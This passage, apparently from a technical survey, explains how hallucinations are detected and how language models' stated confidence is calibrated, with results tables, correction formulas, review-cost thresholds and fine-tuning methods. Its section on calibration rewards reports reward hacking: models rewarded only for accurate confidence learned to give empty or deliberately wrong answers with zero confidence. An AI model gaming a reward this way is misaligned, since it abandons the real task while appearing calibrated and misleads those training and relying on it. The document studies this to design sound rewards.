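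first-token confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log 100

The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability, 0.85 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.5 if ten do. The idea is that uncertainty between several names will appear in the token probabilities as soon as the model begins to write one.

They tested three models on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions. Their comparison includes stated confidence and the agreement in meaning among ten samples:

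| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

First-token confidence averages 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement is statistically significant in only three of the six rows, but it doesn't require generating extra answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen's stated confidence does just as well as first-token confidence. First-token confidence suits short answers, because confidence in the first word of a long report is little help in detecting an error several paragraphs later.

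Long responses are a problem for perplexity too, because averaging can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a response has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and one, a date, with a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 1.10. A response whose 50 tokens all have a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11, so it looks slightly riskier even though none of its tokens is as doubtful as the date.

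*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a response is a hallucination, without generating any extra text. The network processes the response's token probabilities in order. At each position, it receives the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and a few figures calculated from them, such as how evenly the alternatives share the remaining probability. It focuses on the most informative 15% of positions. The network has 5 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the language model's size.

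The order of the probabilities matters. On a benchmark covering ten kinds of task, HALT's network scored 0.670 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to right and wrong responses. The best classifier that used only summary statistics of each response scored 0.430. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the probabilities by processing finished responses, most of which came from other models, so the test doesn't directly measure how well HALT detects a model's own mistakes.

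In a smaller test on responses that Llama generated itself, the results depended heavily on the task. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, HALT had an AUROC of 0.90 and SelfCheckGPT 0.65. On conversational questions, HALT scored 0.65 and SelfCheckGPT 0.91, and on summaries HALT scored 0.59 and SelfCheckGPT 0.68. The SelfCheckGPT figures come from a different paper, so small differences mean little. Shapiro and colleagues did not include stated probabilities in any of their comparisons.

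HALT needs training, and the researchers used about 60,000 labelled responses from public datasets. Each language model also needs its own version of HALT. When the researchers applied the network trained on Llama's probabilities to those of Qwen2.5 7B, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 expected from random guesses. Training a new version takes minutes on one GPU, so retraining is manageable for an organisation that changes models once or twice a year.

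### Small quantised models

Most of these results come from models running at 16 bits per parameter. Mittal and Mittal tested detectors on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B stored at 4 bits, which is closer to how models run on a laptop or phone. They compared a token-probability score, word overlap among five samples, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on 200 trivia questions. They did not test stated probabilities, P(True) or probes.

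| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Word overlap | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |

The methods rank in almost the opposite order on Llama and Qwen, and the researchers conclude that rankings from larger models don't carry over to small quantised ones. The evidence for this is weak because, by their automatic grading, Llama got only 12 of the 200 questions right and Qwen five, so one or two different answers could change the order. For Llama, the 95% interval for semantic entropy runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

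The accuracies of 6% and 2.5% are also suspiciously low. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Gabriel and Wang's study got 52% to 64% right on questions from the same collection. The audit's grader relied mainly on exact matches, so it may have marked correct answers wrong when they were written as full sentences. If so, the detectors were partly predicting which answers were short.

In the audit, word overlap performed about as well as the methods that need a language-inference model, which would take up scarce memory on a small device. Word overlap still needs the five samples. Token probability works without them, and for Qwen it performed almost as well as the best method.

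### Combining signals

Combining two signals helps most when their errors differ, but signals from the same model are often correlated. Gabriel and Wang found an average correlation of 0.67 between first-token confidence and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Combining the two with logistic regression raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, and by at most 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA. These are small gains for generating ten extra answers.

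Adding a stated probability to perplexity takes much less compute, and the two might complement each other. Perplexity depends on how the model worded its answer, whereas the model states the probability after the answer is complete. The OpenHalDet results suggest they might, since the stated probability does relatively well on TruthfulQA, where perplexity is weak for the Llama models. But Li and colleagues did not test combinations, so the size of any gain is unknown.

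Comparing the answer with its source document adds information that the model's own signals may lack. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used a language-inference model with 184 million parameters, run on an ordinary laptop, to estimate whether the source implied the answer. Adding a second score for the similarity between source and answer raised AUROC from 0.795 to 0.873 on question answering and from 0.713 to 0.749 on dialogue.

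Part of that gain may come from how ChatGPT produced the false answers in HaluEval, the benchmark they used. It wrote them to sound plausible, and they resembled the source more than the true answers did, so a higher similarity score counted as a sign of hallucination. Mistakes that a model makes while trying to answer correctly may not follow this pattern, in which case using the score could reduce accuracy.

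### Errors the model repeats with confidence

Every signal that relies on the model's own confidence can miss a falsehood the model has learned as fact. Suppose a public authority raises the contract value above which it must invite tenders, but a model's training text contains only the old figure. The model gives the old figure with high token probability and repeats it in all five samples. It will probably answer yes if asked whether the figure is correct, and state a low probability of error.

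A comparison between trivia and common misconceptions shows the problem. These are the AUROCs in OpenHalDet for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.826 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.616 |
| P(True) | 0.878 | 0.551 |
| Five samples, contradictions | 0.920 | 0.666 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.551 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.917 | 0.769 |

All six signals do worse on TruthfulQA, and P(True) falls almost to chance. The test set is small, so the ranking of the signals is uncertain, but several of the drops are too large to be noise. The stated probability drops less than most of the others, possibly because asking the model to rate an answer leads it to account for the chance that a familiar claim is false.

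Kim and Kang found that such errors are hard for a model to recognise even when it is shown the correct answer. They took questions the models had answered wrongly, supplied the correct answer and asked the models for its probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer a probability 0.008 lower than the one they gave their own wrong answer.

Generating more samples doesn't reveal errors that the model repeats every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and it repeats 12 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones in every sample. Staff who check every answer that differs between samples will review 38 and find 18 errors. The other 62 answers look equally safe, but 12 of them, or 19%, are wrong. Taking fifty samples per question instead of five would not reveal those 12 errors if the model always gives the same answer.

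Probes can catch some of these errors because their training labels come from outside the model. If the labels show that confident answers about procurement thresholds are often wrong, a probe can learn to flag similar answers. The labels don't help with topics that the labelled examples don't cover.

Checking an answer against a document does not depend on the model's beliefs, and Faujdar and Kadvani's detector can do it without a GPU, at about four answers a second on a laptop. The detector performed much worse on summaries than on short answers. Its AUROC on summaries was only 0.567, partly because it read just the first 800 characters of documents that were typically about 3,500 characters long. Splitting each document into chunks and comparing every summary sentence with every chunk raised the AUROC to 0.683 but needed about 20 times as many comparisons. If a question comes without a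 source document, the organisation has to retrieve a reliable one first or ask a person who knows the subject.

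## Correcting the probabilities and choosing a review threshold

Open-weight models usually understate the probability that their answers are wrong, but an organisation can correct these probabilities with its own labelled examples. People check a few hundred answers, and a program calculates how often the answers with each stated probability were wrong. The organisation can then use the corrected probability, the cost of a review and the cost of a missed error to decide which answers a person should check.

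In the earlier 100-response example, the correction replaces the stated probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 with the observed error rates of 0.20, 0.32 and 0.67. The Brier score falls from 0.220 to 0.184, which is better than the 0.210 from giving every response the same probability. AUROC stays at 0.67, and ECE falls to zero only because the same 100 responses are used to both fit and test the correction. The error rate of 0.67 comes from 15 responses and has a standard error of about 0.12, so the real rate could easily be 0.55 or 0.80.

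### Four ways to fit a correction

Histogram binning is the method used in the example. It replaces each stated probability with the error rate in its bin:

q′ = wrong responses in the bin ÷ all responses in the bin

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit a smooth curve instead. Both start from the logit of the stated probability, and the function σ turns the result back into a probability:

logit(q) = ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

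σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Temperature scaling: q′ = σ(logit(q) ÷ T)

Platt scaling: q′ = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. With T = 2, the example's three values become 0.19, 0.25 and 0.45. The last group is wrong 67% of the time, but no temperature can raise its probability above 0.5. Platt scaling can, because b shifts all the values up or down together. With a = 0.82 and b = 1.03, it gives 0.20, 0.32 and 0.67, the same as the bins to two decimals. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a program must first replace a stated 0% or 100% with something like 1% or 99%.

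Isotonic regression chooses the values that fit the outcomes most closely without ever decreasing as q rises. In the example, the error rates already rise with q, so it gives the same result as binning. If only four of the 25 responses with a q of 0.10 had been wrong, their error rate would have been 16%, below the 20% for a q of 0.05. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give all 85 responses an error probability of 0.19.

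Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared three of these methods in a setting close to a small on-premise system. Eleven quantised open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters ran on a MacBook Air and stated their confidence on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. Shen fitted each correction to 200 labelled questions and tested it on the rest. These are some of the calibration errors:

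| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | AUROC, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ARC | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.655 |

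Platt scaling reduced the error in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, which needed no correction. Platt scaling had a lower error than temperature scaling in 15 combinations, and the difference was largest for the smallest models. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right. If a model with that accuracy always gives a confidence above 50%, temperature scaling can't bring the error below 0.245.

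After Platt scaling, the probabilities from Qwen2.5 0.5B have a low calibration error because they match its error rate almost perfectly, but the AUROC column shows that they still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Shen proves that if a correction keeps the answers in the same order, any threshold on the corrected probabilities selects the same answers as some threshold on the original ones. Isotonic regression can leave fewer thresholds to choose from because it merges confidence levels. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to five.

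Histogram binning was less reliable when Zhao and colleagues fitted all four methods to half of their data and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the calibration error was 0.176 without correction, 0.021 with temperature scaling, 0.026 with Platt scaling, 0.078 with isotonic regression and 0.232 with binning. ECE can also make binning look better than it is. In *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of correction methods that doesn't focus on language models, binning ranked well on ECE, but smooth curves did better on the Brier score. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit small datasets. Platt scaling is therefore a sensible first choice with a few hundred labels. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found it the most consistent of the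 four for confidence expressed in words.

### The double softmax mistake

Temperature scaling was designed for neural networks that output logits, and using it on written probabilities can go wrong. A classifier gives each category a score z, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(zⱼ) over all categories

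Standard temperature scaling divides the scores by T before applying softmax. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked models to write a probability for every category. They pointed out that using these probabilities as the scores in the usual formula applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities.

A second softmax can greatly distort the probabilities. If a model writes 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative", it turns them into 0.73 and 0.27. With K categories, no result can exceed e ÷ (K − 1 + e). One of the study's datasets has 60 categories, so a stated probability of 1 would become 0.044. The fitted temperature then has to undo this flattening. On film reviews, where the stated probabilities were overconfident, the best temperature after the second softmax was 0.31, a value that normally indicates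 underconfidence.

Wang and colleagues recover an estimate of the scores by taking the logarithm of each stated probability:

zᵢ = ln(pᵢ) + constant

The constant cancels in the softmax, so its value doesn't matter. With two categories, this gives exactly the temperature formula based on logit(q). For the open model Mixtral 8x7B, temperature scaling on these estimates reduced the calibration error from 16.9% to 4.9% on a six-way emotion task and from 15.3% to 10.0% on the 60-category task. These reductions are relative to the uncorrected estimates, so they measure the benefit of the whole correction, not just of avoiding the second softmax.

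Later work still uses the logit but addresses the limits of applying one temperature to everything. Shen's results favour adding the shift b. Other researchers fit separate corrections for different kinds of question.

### Separate corrections for separate groups

Using a single correction for every task assumes that a stated 0.05 probability of error means the same for a contract summary as for a translated email. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) found that calibration varied with the number of answer options for Laya, a small model that gives a probability for each option in a list. In a test on 1,065 synthetic questions, Laya was overconfident on those with 12 options, with average confidence of 95% and accuracy of 72%, but underconfident on those with three to five options, with confidence of 63% and accuracy of 69%. These opposite errors partly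 cancelled out when the questions were combined, so ECE was 0.073 for the whole set but averaged 0.143 across the groups.

Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the combined ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. Laya isn't a chat model, but the same problem would arise with a chat model that is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

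Separate corrections are simple if every response belongs to one group, such as a department. They get harder when groups overlap, since a question about a contract for medical equipment is both legal and medical. Multicalibration is a method for making the probabilities accurate in each of many overlapping groups. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, applied it to several hallucination scores, including the probability a model states:

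1. A separate model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A clustering program uses these lists to form groups, and one response can belong to several.
3. The program finds the group with the largest calibration error on the labelled data and corrects the scores there.
4. It repeats the third step until the error in every group is below a chosen limit.

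Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are medical and have a q of 0.10, but 30% of those 50 are wrong. Replacing 0.10 with 0.30 for these responses lowers the Brier score on the labelled data by 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.002. In a common version of the algorithm, each step makes the correction that lowers the score most.

Mistral 7B's stated probabilities had these Brier scores before and after multicalibration. The first column is the score of a constant equal to the overall error rate, which follows from the accuracy figures in the study:

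| Test | Constant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.215 | 0.233 | 0.179 |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.250 | 0.396 | 0.229 |
| BIG-bench | 0.237 | 0.353 | 0.215 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.250 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

On three of the four tests, the stated probabilities scored worse than a constant probability before the correction and better afterwards. Most of the gain on the summaries came from removing overconfidence, since the final score is close to the constant's. Valentin and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to fit the correction. For the summaries, that was about 8,000 labelled examples, more than most organisations could label.

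The study doesn't compare multicalibration with a single correction for all responses. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, do, using P(True) from Qwen3-8B instead of a written number. The constants again follow from the model's accuracy:

| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
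| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One set of bins | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary binning accounts for most of the improvement, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro it does little better than giving every answer the same probability. Topic groups lower the score by a further 7% to 23%. They can do this because they change the order of the responses. Two answers with the same stated probability get different corrected probabilities if they belong to different groups. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives an example in which a model states 80% confidence for every answer and 80% are right, but every wrong answer comes from confusing minutes with hours. ECE is zero and correcting the stated confidence alone cannot help, even though the subject of the question predicts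 the errors.

Fedorova and colleagues also grouped responses by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether the model considered several plausible answers. Among computer-security questions with a topic-corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, 75% of the answers were right. Accuracy was 50% when the model had considered several answers and 91% when it hadn't. A language model labeled the responses for these features, so an on-premise system would need an extra query for each response.

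### How many labels to collect

The standard error of an observed error rate r among n labelled responses is:

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Reducing the standard error of the 0.67 error rate from 0.12 to 0.05 would take about 89 responses with a stated probability of 0.40. Only 15% of responses get that number, so a random sample would have to contain almost 600. Staff can label fewer responses in total if they check a larger share of those with a high q. This doesn't distort the error rate for each stated value, provided q alone determines which responses they check, but it does distort the overall error rate.

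Smooth curves need fewer labels because all the responses help to determine one or two parameters. To reach comparably low calibration errors, Khan and Misri needed about 10 labels per group for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling, 40 for histogram binning and 80 for isotonic regression. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling did best. These figures come from questions that a language model wrote and labelled, so real applications may need more labels.

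Theory supports the same conclusion. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), histogram binning with B bins needs a number of labels proportional to B ÷ ε² to reach a calibration error of ε. Fitting a smooth curve first and then binning its output needs a number proportional to B + (1 ÷ ε²). For ten bins and an error of 0.05, these expressions give 4,000 and 410. Both leave out constants that affect the true requirements, so the figures are useful only for comparing the two methods.

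*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested how the number of labelled answers affects calibration, using mathematical questions and scores based on token probabilities. Fifty labelled answers were enough for substantial improvements on most datasets, but two sets of school-level problems needed more for a stable result.

Testing a correction also requires labels. An organisation with 200 labels can split them into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Small differences are still hard to confirm. In one comparison in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), confirming which of two versions of a model had the lower ECE took about 750 labels.

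Correcting probabilities separately for each group requires enough labelled answers in every group. If a department has only ten labelled answers and four are wrong, its observed error rate of 40% is unreliable by itself. One remedy, called shrinkage, moves a small group's rate towards the overall rate. If the overall rate is 20%, adding ten imaginary answers with two errors gives the department 6 errors in 20 answers, or 30%. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) lists several methods that share information between groups in this way.

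### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs R, a missed error costs M, and a review always finds the error. Accepting a response without a review costs q × M on average, so a review is worthwhile if:

q × M > R, or q > R ÷ M

If a review costs 1 and a missed error costs 4, the threshold is 0.25. In the example, this produces the following costs:

| Policy | Reviewed | Errors missed | Total cost |
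|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Threshold on the stated numbers | 15 | 20 | 95 |
| Threshold on the corrected numbers | 40 | 12 | 88 |
| Review everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The correction helps because it raises the middle group's probability from 0.10 to 0.32, which is above the threshold. It matters much more when errors are expensive. If a missed error costs 15, the threshold is 0.067. Using the stated probabilities, staff would leave 60 responses unreviewed and miss 12 errors, for a total cost of 40 + 12 × 15 = 220. Using the corrected probabilities, they would review every response, at a cost of 100.

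Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only a fraction d of them, the threshold rises to R ÷ (d × M). When d is 0.8 and a missed error costs 4, the threshold is 0.31, just below the middle group's 0.32. The correction then saves only 0.6, reducing the total cost from 103 to 102.4. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers, for example on answers with known errors, before it relies on a precise threshold.

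The cost rule assumes that staff can review every answer above the threshold. If they have time for only 40, they should take the 40 with the highest q, and an order-preserving correction doesn't change which 40 those are. False alarms matter most when review time is limited like this. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY compare detectors at fixed false-alarm rates of 1% to 15%. In the example, flagging the responses with a stated probability of 0.40 wrongly flags 5 of the 70 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 7%. Adding those with 0.10 raises the rate to 31%, so a 15% limit would rule out the policy with the lowest total cost.

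An organisation could also skip the correction and choose the threshold that would have cost least on its labelled examples, which would lead to the same choice in this example. Khan and Misri found something similar when they looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate of accepted answers to about 10%. Using one cut-off for all groups accepted 7% of the answers with Laya's original numbers and 46% with corrected numbers. Using a separate cut-off for each group accepted 45% with the original numbers, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. Corrected probabilities are still more convenient, because the organisation can work out a new threshold whenever its costs change.

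### Allowing for luck in the labelled sample

A threshold can look safe just because the labelled sample happened to contain few errors. Among the 60 responses that the corrected policy accepts without review, 20% were wrong, but the real rate could plausibly be as high as about 30%. Shen's procedure calculates such an upper limit for each threshold and allows a threshold only if its limit is below the maximum error rate the organisation will tolerate. The limit is higher when there are more thresholds to choose from, since one of them is more likely to look good by chance.

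To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of accepted answers are wrong, an organisation needs a sample of 29 accepted answers with no errors if it fixed the threshold in advance. If it chose among 20 thresholds, it needs 57.

With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set qualified:

| Model and questions | Answers accepted | Error rate among them |
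|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None qualified at 10%. Qwen2.5 14B did have an error rate below 10% on ARC, but 200 labels were too few to prove it.

### Changes that make a correction out of date

A correction records how often a particular model was wrong on particular questions when it stated particular numbers. Several changes can break that link:

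- **The mix of questions.** Shen chose thresholds on ARC that kept the error rate below 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded 20%, by between 1 and 31 percentage points.
- **The model version.** A better model may keep stating 95% confidence while making fewer mistakes, so the old correction would send too many answers to staff. In Shen's tests, one temperature shared by all models and tasks left an average calibration error of 0.157, and a separate one for each combination left 0.072.
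- **The prompt.** When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, they remained overconfident and a correction still worked. That doesn't mean the old correction would have worked with the new prompt.
- **The numerical precision.** Tao and colleagues found only small effects of quantisation on calibration. But if a model that used to write 95 now writes 90 for the same answers, they may land on the other side of the threshold.

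The question mix is the hardest of these to control because it can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a new type of document raises the error rate of responses with a stated error probability of 0.05 from 20% to 30%. Their error rate is now above the review threshold of 0.25, but the correction still assigns them 0.20, so they go unreviewed. Accepting them costs 60 × (0.30 × 4 − 1) = 12 more per 100 responses than reviewing them would.

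Khan and Misri tested calibration on unfamiliar questions using 33 versions of Laya. Fitting a separate temperature for each group improved calibration for 31 versions when the test questions came from the same seven datasets as the labelled ones, but for only 21 when they came from a dataset left out of the fitting. A random test split can therefore make a correction look more reliable than it will be on questions from new datasets.

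Staff don't see accepted answers during review, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of them to find out whether they have become worse. With 100 checked answers, the standard error around a 20% error rate is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a rise to 30% most of the time. The organisation can also track how often the model outputs each probability. This requires no labels, and a sudden change can serve as a warning, but error rates can rise even when these frequencies stay the same.

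After a planned change of model or prompt, the old labels no longer apply, because they describe the old system's answers. If the organisation has kept the questions and reference answers, it can use them to generate and grade new answers, then fit a new correction.

### How users read a displayed confidence

Some applications show the probability to the user instead of sending doubtful answers to a reviewer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how people understand such displays, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 Americans and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

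Interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "85% confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its sources. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so it didn't need checking again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

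In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with confident or cautious wording, or nothing extra.

The displays had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Word labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

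Once participants learned whether an answer was right, their trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, across right and wrong answers together. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes are especially damaging and that cautious displays may be safer. But high confidence had raised trust to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would make people check an answer before acting on it.

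Showing a model's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI showed high certainty (an average of about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). An overconfident model could therefore make its users slightly overconfident too.

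Showing people poorly calibrated probabilities can improve their own calibration more than showing them well-calibrated ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. When they later worked without the classifier, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. They had learned to avoid extreme judgements, but their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. The experiment was about training people, so it doesn't support using uncorrected probabilities to set a review threshold.

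Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a confidence score represents and how the system calculates it. With a corrected probability, an application could do this in one sentence, such as "In our tests, about one in five answers with this rating was wrong." That wording makes clear that the system has not verified the answer, though nobody in these studies tested whether people understand it better than a percentage.

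## Training open models to state better probabilities

A correction changes a stated probability after the model has written it. Anyone with the model's weights can also train the model to write a different probability. Training can improve how the probabilities rank the answers, which most simple corrections leave unchanged. But training needs more data and computing than a correction, and it can change the answers as well as the probabilities.

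### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of the output it should produce. For confidence training, each example needs a target number, but nobody knows the real chance that a particular answer is right. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of question. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, measured accuracy separately for each question:

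1. The model answers a training question ten times, writing out its reasoning.
2. A program compares the answers with the reference answer. If seven are right, the target confidence is 70.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write 70 after its answers to that question. Only the confidence tokens count towards the loss, so the training doesn't directly teach any answers.

They trained two small models with LoRA on GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, and also tested them on harder maths (MATH-500) and school science (ARC-Challenge):

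| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.506 → 0.813 | 0.207 → 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.496 → 0.630 | 0.473 → 0.178 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.539 → 0.726 | 0.225 → 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.496 → 0.677 | 0.193 → 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.599 → 0.603 | 0.379 → 0.259 |

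Calibration improved more reliably than ranking. On MATH-500, Qwen's calibration error fell by a third, but its AUROC hardly changed. When the researchers trained Llama on random targets, its calibration error on GSM8K still fell from 0.207 to about 0.11. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require targets that matched the questions. Random targets can't teach a model which answers are doubtful, so the higher AUROCs are better evidence that the training worked than the lower calibration errors are.

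Accuracy rose too, apparently because the trained Llama model checked its work more often. It checked its work in about 20% of responses, up from less than 1.5% before training, and its responses became longer. Some of the large gain on MATH-500 could also come from a change in answer format.

If the model gets a question right seven times out of ten, all ten attempts get a target of 70, including the three wrong ones. The training can therefore teach the model which questions are hard for it, but not which of its attempts failed.

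Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the repeated sampling. They need only one answer to each question and a label of right or wrong. Their loss considers every number the model might have written:

loss = sum over numbers of probability of the number × (number ÷ 100 − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is wrong and the model has a 0.6 probability of writing 90 and a 0.4 probability of writing 50, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Training lowers this loss by shifting probability to smaller numbers. As with the Brier score, the average loss is lowest when the model states its real chance of being right.

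Training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents, cut Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error on new HotpotQA questions from 0.480 to 0.041. Its average calibration error on four other question sets fell from 0.226 to 0.125. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, from 0.631 to 0.421 on HotpotQA and from 0.315 to 0.254 on the other sets. A training recipe that works well on one model may therefore work less well on another.

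### A reward for right answers and accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

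reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

Suppose the model states a confidence c of 0.8:

- If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.96.
- If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0 − (0.8 − 0)² = −0.64.

With a stated confidence of 0.3, the reward would be 0.51 for a correct answer and −0.09 for a wrong one. This reward is equivalent to the one in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a model earns the most on average by stating its real chance of being right.

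A model could also make its confidence perfectly accurate by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. The correctness term in the reward removes the incentive to do this. If the model states its real chance of being right, its average reward is the square of that chance, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

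The form of the penalty also matters. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. With it, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. In a game of predicting random draws, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, but accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit rewards in this way on practical datasets too, and gives conditions that rule the problem out.

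The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The researchers had removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. "Other tasks" is the average over six sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions:

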